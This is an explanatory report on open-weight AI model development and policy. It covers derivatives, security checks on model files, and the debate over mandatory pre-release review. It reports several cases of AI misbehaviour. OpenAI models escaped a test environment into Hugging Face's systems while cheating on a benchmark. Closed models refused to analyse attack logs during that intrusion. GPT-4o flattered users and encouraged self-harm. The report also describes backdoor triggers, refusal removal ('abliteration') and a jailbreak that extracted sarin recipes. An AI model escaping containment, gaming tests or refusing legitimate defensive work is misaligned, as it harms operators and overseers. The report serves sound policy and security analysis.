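# Open development of AI models and security checks on their contents

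## What gets released, who makes it, and what can be checked

Open development of AI models is the practice of publishing trained models online so that other people can download them, run them on their own hardware, change them and publish the result. Companies, universities, volunteer groups and private individuals all do this. Most of them use Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website where people publish and download models). It has 18 million users, according to Diario TI's *Hugging Face proyecta 100 millones de desarrolladores tras el acuerdo con Nvidia*, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it. Hugging Face's live listing, *Models*, shows 3,192,960 models.

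Many governments, security specialists and AI developers want to know what openly developed AI models contain and can do, preferably before the models spread. Whether anyone can find that out without ending the freedom to publish depends on what people release, who they are, and what "checking" means. The term covers at least four activities, which protect different people.

### Weights and access to them

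A language or image model is a very large mathematical function. It turns an input, such as a question, into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a long series of steps, and turns the result into an output. The weights are the numbers that determine the result of each step. Training sets them, and a large model has billions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, calls them the fundamental parameters that define a model's behaviour. Much of the difficulty of checking models arises because nobody can read weights the way they would read a program. For example, a model may reliably refuse to explain nerve gas, but its file contains only numbers and no line that states this refusal.

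A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access to the answers, as Anthropic does with Claude. The maker of such a closed model can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace the model overnight. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its maker gives up all of these powers on the day of release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 an update made the closed model GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because it cannot reach the copies. A developer may ship safety filters with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filters off.

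Publication cannot be undone, so much of the policy debate is about what should happen just before it. Pre-release review means someone other than the developer examines a model before it goes public. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, for example from a monitored service to public weights, and can still stop partway.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though many people use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, requires the weights, the code and sufficiently detailed information about the training data, all under a licence that permits reuse. Few well-known releases meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the required data information. Some developers do release their training data. Ai2 (2026), an American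 research institute, publishes it along with its weights, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used Hugging Face's own logs, found that the share of downloads from the site going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Training data can show checkers where a model might have picked up a dangerous skill or a planted behaviour, and without it they can study only the finished weights.

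### From a laboratory's release to a hobbyist's upload

In August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with about 27 billion weights. It gathered likes faster than any previous model on the Hugging Face hub, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A hobbyist might want a version that writes in the style of an old detective novel.

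The hobbyist downloads the weights and starts by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. A few thousand passages of detective fiction may be enough to shift its style. To save memory, many people leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a much smaller set of numbers that the computer adds to the originals as a correction.

The hobbyist then finds someone else's fine-tune of the same Qwen model, likes the dialogue it produces, and merges it with their own. In the simplest kind of merge, each new weight is a weighted average of the two old ones, say 0.6 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. This takes no training data and little computing power, and the hobbyist may know nothing about how the other person trained their model.

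The merged model is still too big for a home computer, because its 27 billion weights take up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Quantization, the usual form of compression, rounds every weight to a coarser value. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up roughly 13.5 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. Longpre and colleagues found that compressed models made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before, while merges stayed near 1%.

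Finally, the hobbyist uploads the files to a hub, picks a licence, names the parent model in a tag and perhaps writes a model card, a page describing what the model is for and how it was made. All of this is self-reported. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these records for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that documentation gets sparser as models are passed on and adapted. A third of all models had no card. Where a parent and its derivative both had one, the derivative's was on average about half as long, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contained wording that marks automatically generated text. The licence changed in 15% of some 320,000 parent–derivative pairs, usually from a restrictive one to a more permissive one, and sometimes in violation of the parent's terms.

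Every model made from another in these ways is a derivative, and so is a model made by editing another's weights directly, without any training. Creators use direct editing, among other methods, to remove a model's trained tendency to refuse requests, and they publish the resulting uncensored models under labels such as "abliterated". Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards or adds harmful ability. It can be unintentional. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose.

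The derivatives of a released model soon outnumber the original. IBM's Granite 3.1, which Laufer and colleagues use as their example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, thirteen as compressed copies and five as fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had derivatives of their own. A check of IBM's release, however careful, would have covered only one of the 147 models in the family.

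People also often run a derivative of a model instead of the laboratory's version. Hugging Face's page of trending models lists 117,000 downloads for the Chinese company DeepSeek's own upload of its model V4.1-Flash-1017, and 1.38 million for a compressed copy uploaded by another group. The page also includes two other derivatives of that model whose names indicate that they no longer refuse requests.

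### The freelance creators

A freelance creator is a person or small group who trains, modifies or republishes models outside a large laboratory, often under a pseudonym. Very few train a large model from scratch, because individuals usually cannot afford the computing power. Most fine-tune, merge or compress existing models, or build adapters for artistic styles. Other developers now rely on some of these creators. Unsloth, for example, is a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune builds of other people's models. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August 2026 figures, ranks it as the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, after Qwen and Google.

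The best evidence of who supplies the models people use comes from Longpre and colleagues' analysis of download logs, which cover 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Before 2023, companies' models accounted for about 70% of downloads and those from users without an affiliation for 17%. By 2025, the companies' share had fallen to 37% and the unaffiliated users' share had risen to 39%. When the researchers excluded downloads of models more than a year old, most of which come from automated software, one unaffiliated user, Bingsu, accounted for 5.3% of all downloads over the whole period, ahead of Facebook's 4.6%. Organisations that repackage models for easier use, mainly three of them, accounted for another 22% in the last year of the data.

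These are shares of downloads, so they measure whose models people download, not how many models each group publishes. "Unaffiliated" means little more than that the account belongs to no organisation, and the category presumably includes some professionals publishing in their spare time. The Qwen family gives a rough idea of output. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. Hugging Face (2026) counted over 113,000 derivatives of them in March. The count was 151,448 in August and had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Some 180 to 210 new derivatives appeared every day through the first seven months of the year. Companies made some of these, but there are several hundred derivatives for each original.

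Any count of the Qwen family depends on what is accepted as evidence that a model was derived from Qwen. Hugging Face's March figure is 113,000, or over 200,000 if it includes every model tagged Qwen. Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

Most uploaded models are rarely downloaded. When Longpre and colleagues collected their data, the hub had 1.88 million models. About a million of them had fewer than 200 downloads each and together made up 2.4% of all downloads, while 2,875 models accounted for 49.6%. (Hugging Face's March report attributes that share to just 200 models, but the researchers counted the top 200 from each week over five years.) A checker with a small staff could therefore cover half of all downloads by looking at fewer than three thousand models. That is sensible for dangers that grow with the number of users, such as malware, but it does much less against a model that only one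 ill-intentioned person needs to find. Checking everything would mean keeping up with about two million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or some 6,500 a day, though that figure includes datasets and small applications.

### Four kinds of check

A file scan automatically searches a model's files for malicious code or instructions without running the model. This is useful because some older formats, especially Python's "pickle", store not only weights but also instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file, and an attacker can add their own. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and labels. The scan protects the person who downloads the model and anything else on their machine or network. The scanner needs only the file, so a hub can scan every upload without asking its author for anything.

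Looking for hidden behaviour is much harder, because the behaviour is hidden in the weights themselves. The standard worry is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs until a prompt mentions a particular company, and then leave a security hole. Testers who do not know the trigger can try a million ordinary prompts and see nothing wrong. Casper and colleagues argue that long chains of modification make the problem worse, since any contributor can introduce such behaviour and it becomes difficult to tell afterwards who did. This search protects the downloader and the people who rely on what the downloader builds. It requires the weights and the means to run the model and record its internal activity. It also helps a great deal to have the training data and a trustworthy copy of the parent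 model for comparison.

A capability test measures what a model can do in a dangerous field such as cyberattack or biology. It is meant to protect third parties rather than the downloader, such as a hospital whose network someone attacks or the public exposed to a pathogen. A downloader who wants help causing such harm would see a high score as a reason to choose the model.

Testers can learn a good deal about a closed model by sending questions through the company's service. Testing an open-weight model requires more, because anyone who downloads it can alter it. Its refusals are weak evidence of what it knows. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard got past the restrictions on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot, through conversation within a week, and then obtained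 bomb-making instructions and recipes for sarin. Casper and colleagues therefore want evaluators to tamper with a model themselves and measure it afterwards, which requires access to the weights, computing power and experts in the dangerous field. Even a high score does not establish the marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow.

Provenance is evidence of who made a model, what they made it from, and whether anyone has altered it since. The simplest form is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if even one bit of the file does. If the developer publishes and signs the hash, a downloader can confirm that a copy is genuine and not an impostor's. Provenance can also help third parties such as investigators, who have a place to start if they know a harmful model's origin. A derivative's hash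 never matches its parent's, so checking whether one model descends from another requires the developer's cooperation or access to the weights of both models. A valid signature proves only that a model is authentic, and a dangerous model can have one.

These checks can give different results for the same model. Suppose someone copies a small, harmless translation model and adds code to the file that sends a stranger the saved passwords of anyone who opens it. A capability test will correctly pass the model, and a search for backdoors in the weights will find none, because the weights are unchanged. A file scan may catch the added code, and comparing the file's fingerprint with the original's would show that the file has changed. The code is simple to remove by copying the weights into a format that can hold nothing else and discarding the rest of the file.

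CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models whose refusals have been removed. If an uncensored derivative of a powerful model is saved in a numbers-only format, a scan finds no malicious code because the file contains none. Its provenance may also be accurate, with the parent and the alteration both stated in the name. Thexperson who downloads it gets the model described, and any victim is somebody else. For instance, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. How much harm a text model could do depends on its parent. Removing the refusals from a small model with little knowledge of chemistry makes it answer chemistry questions more freely, but not more accurately. If the parent does have dangerous knowledge, nobody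 can clean the file, because the same weights produce the useful answers and the dangerous ones. People must instead decide whether anyone should publish the model, host it or have access to it.

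## The case for open release and broad participation

Supporters of open release generally accept that some people will misuse published models. They think closing models off would do more harm, because a few companies would control an important technology, and outsiders could no longer examine it, adapt it or use it to defend themselves. These arguments rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

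### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Reports followed that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models, though a White House official called one of these reports "baseless speculation". On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models.

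Accounts differ on who organised the open letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft, which hosts the text, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* names Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who shared it in his first post on X. Meta, Mistral, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation were also among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories before closing the list. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories are companies and organisations, so freelance creators are represented only indirectly, through organisations such as Unsloth.

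The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories conclude that governments should manage these risks without prohibiting open weights. They want more computing power for startups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" from policymakers. They also defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs) but want targeted rules against its unlawful forms.

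Most of this is an argument against a ban and leaves the question of pre-release review largely open. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation, but they do not say who should do it or what should happen when a model does badly. They also want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms", but they concede that nobody can recall a model after release, so by the time someone has demonstrated a harm, it is too late to withdraw the model that caused it.

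Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, and Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that wider adoption would raise its sales. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, would benefit from cheaper ones. OpenAI sells mostly closed models, but Forlini suggests that it may fear letting the government decide which models a company can offer. Sellers of closed models would gain customers from a crackdown, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) observes. Because both sides have money at stake, the number of signatories is weak evidence that their arguments are right.

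### How the position developed

The letter restates views that took shape in 2023, when governments began to discuss licences for AI developers. That year 1,821 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, including the security specialist Bruce Schneier, Meta's Yann LeCun and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. They accepted that people can abuse open models, but said that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They said they disagreed about how open-source AI should be managed and released, so the statement does not commit them to any particular rule.

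Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, went much further. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard concluded that governments should regulate the use of models but not their development. Under his proposal, anyone who caused harm with a model would be liable for it. People who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and some connections would need a safety audit first.

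Howard argues that a model only calculates numbers, and so cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. This distinction between a model and its use is hard to rely on when a model is published, because no regulator can identify its users. Liability also works poorly when the offender is anonymous or the damage is too great for anyone to pay for. Howard replies that weights will leak and spread anyway, and that protecting dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, is a much smaller job than policing the world's computers.

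He also believed there was time to learn, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. When he wrote, the best open models were weaker than GPT-4. Kimi K3's results three years later support his view that open developers could catch up, but make it harder to argue that governments have time to wait.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, made a more cautious version of the case in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). "Dual-use" here refers to large general-purpose models that could also pose serious security risks. Before the report came out, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had urged the government to take great care over any regulation of open models.

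NTIA considered three approaches, one of which was to restrict the weights. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists several ways to do this, including a ban on wide distribution, export controls, compulsory staged release and government approval before publication. Restrictions might keep models trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons, and might slow rival countries. But they would also hinder outside safety research, push investment abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept publishing. They could also miss existing harms, because the image models used to make child abuse material fall well below the threshold of 10 billion parameters, or weights, for a dual-use model. Some commenters added that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, though other lawyers dispute this.

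Another approach was to promote openness or leave it alone. That would burden developers least and help small businesses and academics, but the government would learn less about the risks and might make some of them worse. NTIA preferred a third course, in which the government monitors the field and builds the expertise to respond. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises against restricting weights "at this time" but keeps open the option of restricting them for certain classes of model in future.

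The report's conclusion depends heavily on when it was written, though people sometimes cite it as an endorsement of open release. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA wrote that quantifying marginal risks and benefits was "extremely difficult" and that it could offer little insight into future models. It recommended gathering evidence because it had too little to justify a restriction. A government with better evidence now could reach a different conclusion by the same reasoning.

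### Dependence on a few firms

Howard argues that a law requiring developers to guarantee that a model is safe would concentrate power. Nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is impossible to misuse, so developers could comply only by keeping the weights and offering the public a restricted service. Their own staff could still fine-tune the full model, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so the developers' lead would grow. Governments and rich companies could train their own models, and criminals could steal them, while everyone else would have only the service. Howard thinks this gap could destroy a free society if AI becomes extremely powerful, and that the rules are unnecessary if it does not.

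The 2026 signatories argue, on more commercial grounds, that customers who hold the weights cannot be locked in to one supplier and that competition among suppliers lowers prices. Nearly 200 startups made a similar plea that week. Suhail Doshi, a founder of one of them, predicted that a ban on Chinese models would put hundreds of companies out of business at once and send the survivors' money to Anthropic.

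In June, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after a dispute over a security vulnerability, Axios reports. Businesses that depended on them had to wait or switch, whereas a model on their own machines would have kept working. No company or government can take away a model that users run themselves. This protects users such as hospitals, but the signatories concede that it is also a risk, since criminals can keep using the model too.

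In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) examined everything that goes into an AI system, including data, labour and computing power. They found that publishing models does not by itself loosen large companies' hold on the industry. For example, people can download an open model for free, but many then need Nvidia's chips to run it.

Supporters can answer that removing one kind of dependence is worthwhile even if others remain. Longpre and colleagues describe the open-model market before late 2022 as highly concentrated, and companies' share of downloads has since fallen by almost half. But most freelance work still starts from a model that a large company paid to train. If Alibaba stopped publishing, people would keep the Qwen models they have, but those models would slowly go out of date.

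### Many eyes

The idea that somebody is likely to notice a fault the makers missed, if anyone can inspect a program, comes from open-source software. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* applies it to Chinese models, which American researchers and government evaluators can test because the weights are public. If Washington restricted access, people elsewhere would still use the models, but Americans would know less about them.

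The comparison with software has two weaknesses. The first is that nobody can read a model's weights and correct a fault as a programmer can with a line of code, and without the training data outsiders often cannot tell where a behaviour came from. Widder and colleagues object that people too often apply ideas of openness from software to AI systems that those ideas do not fit. The second is that some users will not want a flaw fixed. A software flaw usually endangers the person running the program, who therefore wants the corrected version. But if a model's flaw is that it helps people make weapons, the users of most concern, those who want to make weapons, will prefer to keep the old version.

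Access to a model's weights allows research that a chat service does not. Researchers can record the model's internal activity, fine-tune it to bring out abilities that its refusals conceal, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same version. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in a comment that NTIA cites, called weights essential for several kinds of research on security, safety and interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour). Missing training data is a reason to publish more, not less. But few well-known releases include that data, so the argument that public scrutiny exposes flaws supports the ideal of open-source AI better than it supports most of the models people actually download.

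### Defenders and attackers

The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and respond. Their best example is a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and entered its production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). When closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs, Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that this model helped analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

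This shows that refusals can obstruct legitimate defence, and that a defender may need a model that no supplier can switch off. However, Hugging Face did not necessarily need a model as strong as the attacker's, and a closed developer could lift the refusals for security teams whose identity it has verified. Supporters of open models would reply that an organisation under attack may have no time to apply for such an exemption, and may not want to send its logs to another company.

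Futurum Group's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* raises the further objections that attackers can download the same models and use them without refusals, and that most corporate security teams lack the hardware and skill to run them. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders. The Hugging Face case cannot settle whether it does, because it is a single incident with an unusually well-equipped defender.

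### Adaptation and outside research

Another argument for openness is that people who do a job know what a good answer looks like and which mistakes are serious, and a distant developer cannot learn this for every trade. With access to a model's weights, these people can fine-tune it for their own work, keep a version that suits them and run it offline. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, considers open models important for analysing sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing.

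Someone who knows a task well may still overlook dangers to other people, and even fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safeguards. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), independent researcher Burak Oktenli therefore proposes testing high-risk systems as people run them, including their tools, permissions and network access. The proposal suits a hospital, which inspectors can visit, but does little about an anonymous user with a powerful computer at home.

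Outsiders who tinker with models also produce knowledge that others can use. The Center for Democracy and Technology told NTIA that researchers had used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small French model, to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online collective of volunteers, argued that open weights let far more people work on safety than the few employed by large laboratories. Howard adds that OpenAI and Anthropic justify building powerful models partly by saying that safety researchers need access to the best ones. If so, researchers outside those companies probably need access too.

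Discoveries about how to change models also help people who want to misuse them. A tenfold saving on fine-tuning makes harmful fine-tuning cheaper too, and the people who worked out how to remove refusals were also tinkering. If developers instead gave selected researchers private access, they would be choosing who may study their products. They would probably not choose people with pseudonyms and no institution, like many of EleutherAI's early volunteers.

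### What review would cost a freelancer

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same whether a model has a hundred users or a hundred million, because someone has to work out whether the rule applies, prepare documents, arrange tests and answer questions. If a review costs $50,000, gpt-oss-120b, with over three million downloads a month, would cover it at less than two cents per download in the first month. For a hobbyist's model with 200 downloads, the review would cost $250 per download, and about a million models on Hugging Face have fewer downloads than that. Most hobbyists earn nothing from their models, so they would stop publishing rather than pay.

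Oktenli expects mandatory testing to favour large companies, which can absorb months of legal and compliance costs. NTIA thought even monitoring could be expensive for smaller firms. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, compares an approval agency to a "DMV", the American office that issues driving licences, and warns of long waits. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive with almost no amateurs, as the drug industry does under strict rules.

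Requiring a licence to build models would go further than requiring a test, because newcomers would need permission before they could compete. Howard expects established companies to gain influence over the licensing board, which would decide who may build the most powerful technology. He noted that many of the people who wrote the white paper he was criticising had connections to OpenAI and Google. Both companies have since signed the 2026 letter, so incumbents do not all push for restrictions, though they could still benefit from a licensing requirement they did not ask for. Neither Howard nor Oktenli measures the effect, and its size would depend on how a government designs the rules.

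Amodei points to industry proposals that would test only the most capable models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and academia. This would protect a student who trains a small model from scratch, but it might not protect a freelancer who spends a weekend fine-tuning Kimi K3, because the result is still one of the most capable models in the world. If reviewers test only Moonshot's original model, the freelancer pays nothing, but many people will use versions that nobody has tested. If every derivative needs its own review, the freelancer must pay for tests of abilities that Moonshot created.

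## The case for mandatory review before release

Supporters of mandatory review think a few models are too dangerous for their developers alone to decide whether to publish them. They argue that some models will give people serious help in causing mass harm. Once a developer has published such a model's weights, nobody can recall them or monitor what people do with them. Supporters therefore want these models tested before release, when a test can reveal the danger before the weights are public. Governments can limit the requirement to the few most capable models, which would exempt almost all developers.

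Few people dispute that model weights cannot be recalled once they are published. The other premises are largely empirical, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Help with mass harm

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities this year, including some in every major operating system and browser. In biology, much of the evidence comes from tests of knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's August 2025 results on a test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how that textbooks leave out. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of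 human experts.

Even if a model scores highly on such a test, someone building a weapon must still obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. In cybersecurity, the doubt is different because the skill that helps an attacker find a weakness also helps the owner fix it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that Howard criticised, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) thought that automated searches for vulnerabilities might help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders could patch faster than attackers could strike. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Dario Amodei worries that biology will favour attackers, because capable models might quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

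### Irreversibility

One argument for mandatory review is that releasing a dangerous model is harder to undo than delaying a harmless one. Once a developer publishes a dangerous model, people can misuse it for as long as copies exist, whereas if reviewers hold back a harmless model for two months, its users lose only those two months.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe a thousand times as harmful as a two-month delay for testing. The expected harm from publishing it untested equals that of ten delays, so testing is worthwhile if it would catch more than one dangerous model in ten. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected harm is a tenth of that from one delay, and even a perfect test is not worth the wait. The irreversibility of release is therefore a strong argument for review only if a catastrophe is likely enough.

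A model can also become more dangerous after release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model, for example with better prompts or by connecting it to a search engine. Only a company that still hosts its model can respond to these discoveries. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that what matters after publication is whether anyone can still control the people and companies who adapt the model, and argues against releasing the most capable systems openly. Running a model is also much cheaper than training one, so many more people can misuse a dangerous model than could build it.

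Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare publishing the weights of a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction to publishing a bioweapon "cookbook". They think releasing such a model may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use these weapons.

But keeping weights private may only delay others' access to a model's capabilities. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduced new results within one or two years. The lead is now shorter. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight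 models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If one developer holds a model back, another may release an equally capable one within a year.

Supporters of review reply that a delay is useful if defenders use the time. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) describes a "defenders window" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a period when the best models help secure important systems before attackers have anything comparable. A six-month delay could help a great deal against cyberattacks, since programmers can fix many flaws in that time. It would help less against a pathogen if vaccines and stockpiles take years to prepare.

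### What a test can reveal

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability, but it is much harder to prove that a model lacks one, since they may have missed the right prompt or tool. Anderljung and colleagues described the testing methods of 2023 as early-stage and warned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that there is still no agreed way to evaluate even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. It criticises an OpenAI proposal for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating. Hendrycks and colleagues are less concerned about the lack of agreed methods and think manual testing can be good enough to estimate a risk. They want government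 testers because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified.

The weaker the tests, the more it matters which rule applies to unclear results. Weak tests will let dangerous models through if developers may publish unless testers demonstrate a danger, and will hold up harmless ones if developers must demonstrate safety first. A demand for "mandatory testing" does not specify which rule applies. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

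### Which models count

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes obligations for companies that train models using more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Lehane likewise wants rules for a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and none for startups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier.

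Dangerous ability may not stay with a handful of companies, which would complicate mandatory review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A law that covered only the most capable models at any given time would keep the number of reviews small, but it would exempt last year's models even if they were as dangerous as ever. Covering every model above a fixed level of danger would avoid this, but the number of reviews would grow as more developers reached that level.

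Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capability may then make sense. Such a threshold would catch a dangerous model from a small company, which Anthropic's financial conditions would miss. But somebody would have to test a model to learn whether it met the threshold, so the rule would still place some burden on small developers. An inexpensive preliminary test would reduce that burden but not remove it.

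### Amodei's position

Amodei issued a statement on 27 July 2026, after Anthropic refused to sign the open letter defending open weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

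He called for testing: "All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing." The tests would take place before release and cover cyber risks, biological risks and the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions (alignment risk). He welcomed the industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely. In his view, the tests should determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree.

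He worried about misuse, but he worried more that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI, which would be a danger whether or not they published the weights. To counter that danger, he proposed keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation.

Amodei did not say in July what should happen to a model that failed. Anthropic's June framework offers governments several options, including fines, a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, an order to restrict access to models already in use. A company could not follow that last order for weights it had already published. The framework also calls for outside evaluators to review a company's risk reports regularly, but does not require them to finish a review before each release. This works much better for hosted models, which a company can withdraw after release, than for open ones.

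WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei, in an essay of 30 November, called for government agencies or organisations they license to do the testing. He also wanted to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. How far Anthropic would go in legislation is less clear. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that a leaked draft bill from the company would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model.

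Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks and others accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight AI. He admits that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this "has never been my goal".

This answer is good on the ban but incomplete on testing, which could also help Anthropic. A closed model might pass because its maker monitors users, while an open model with the same abilities might fail. OpenAI, which did sign the letter, also wants mandatory safety rules, though Lehane warns against turning them into "open-weights policy by another name". Since OpenAI has much the same commercial interest, its support does little to remove the suspicion. Whether or not the suspicion is justified, the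 premises should be judged on their evidence.

### Openness as a business choice

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (August 2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, criticised the Trump administration for apparently leaving open models out of its voluntary safety reviews. He agrees that banning open models as a category would be a terrible idea. But he regards publishing the weights as a business decision, which should not excuse a company from reducing the foreseeable risks of its product.

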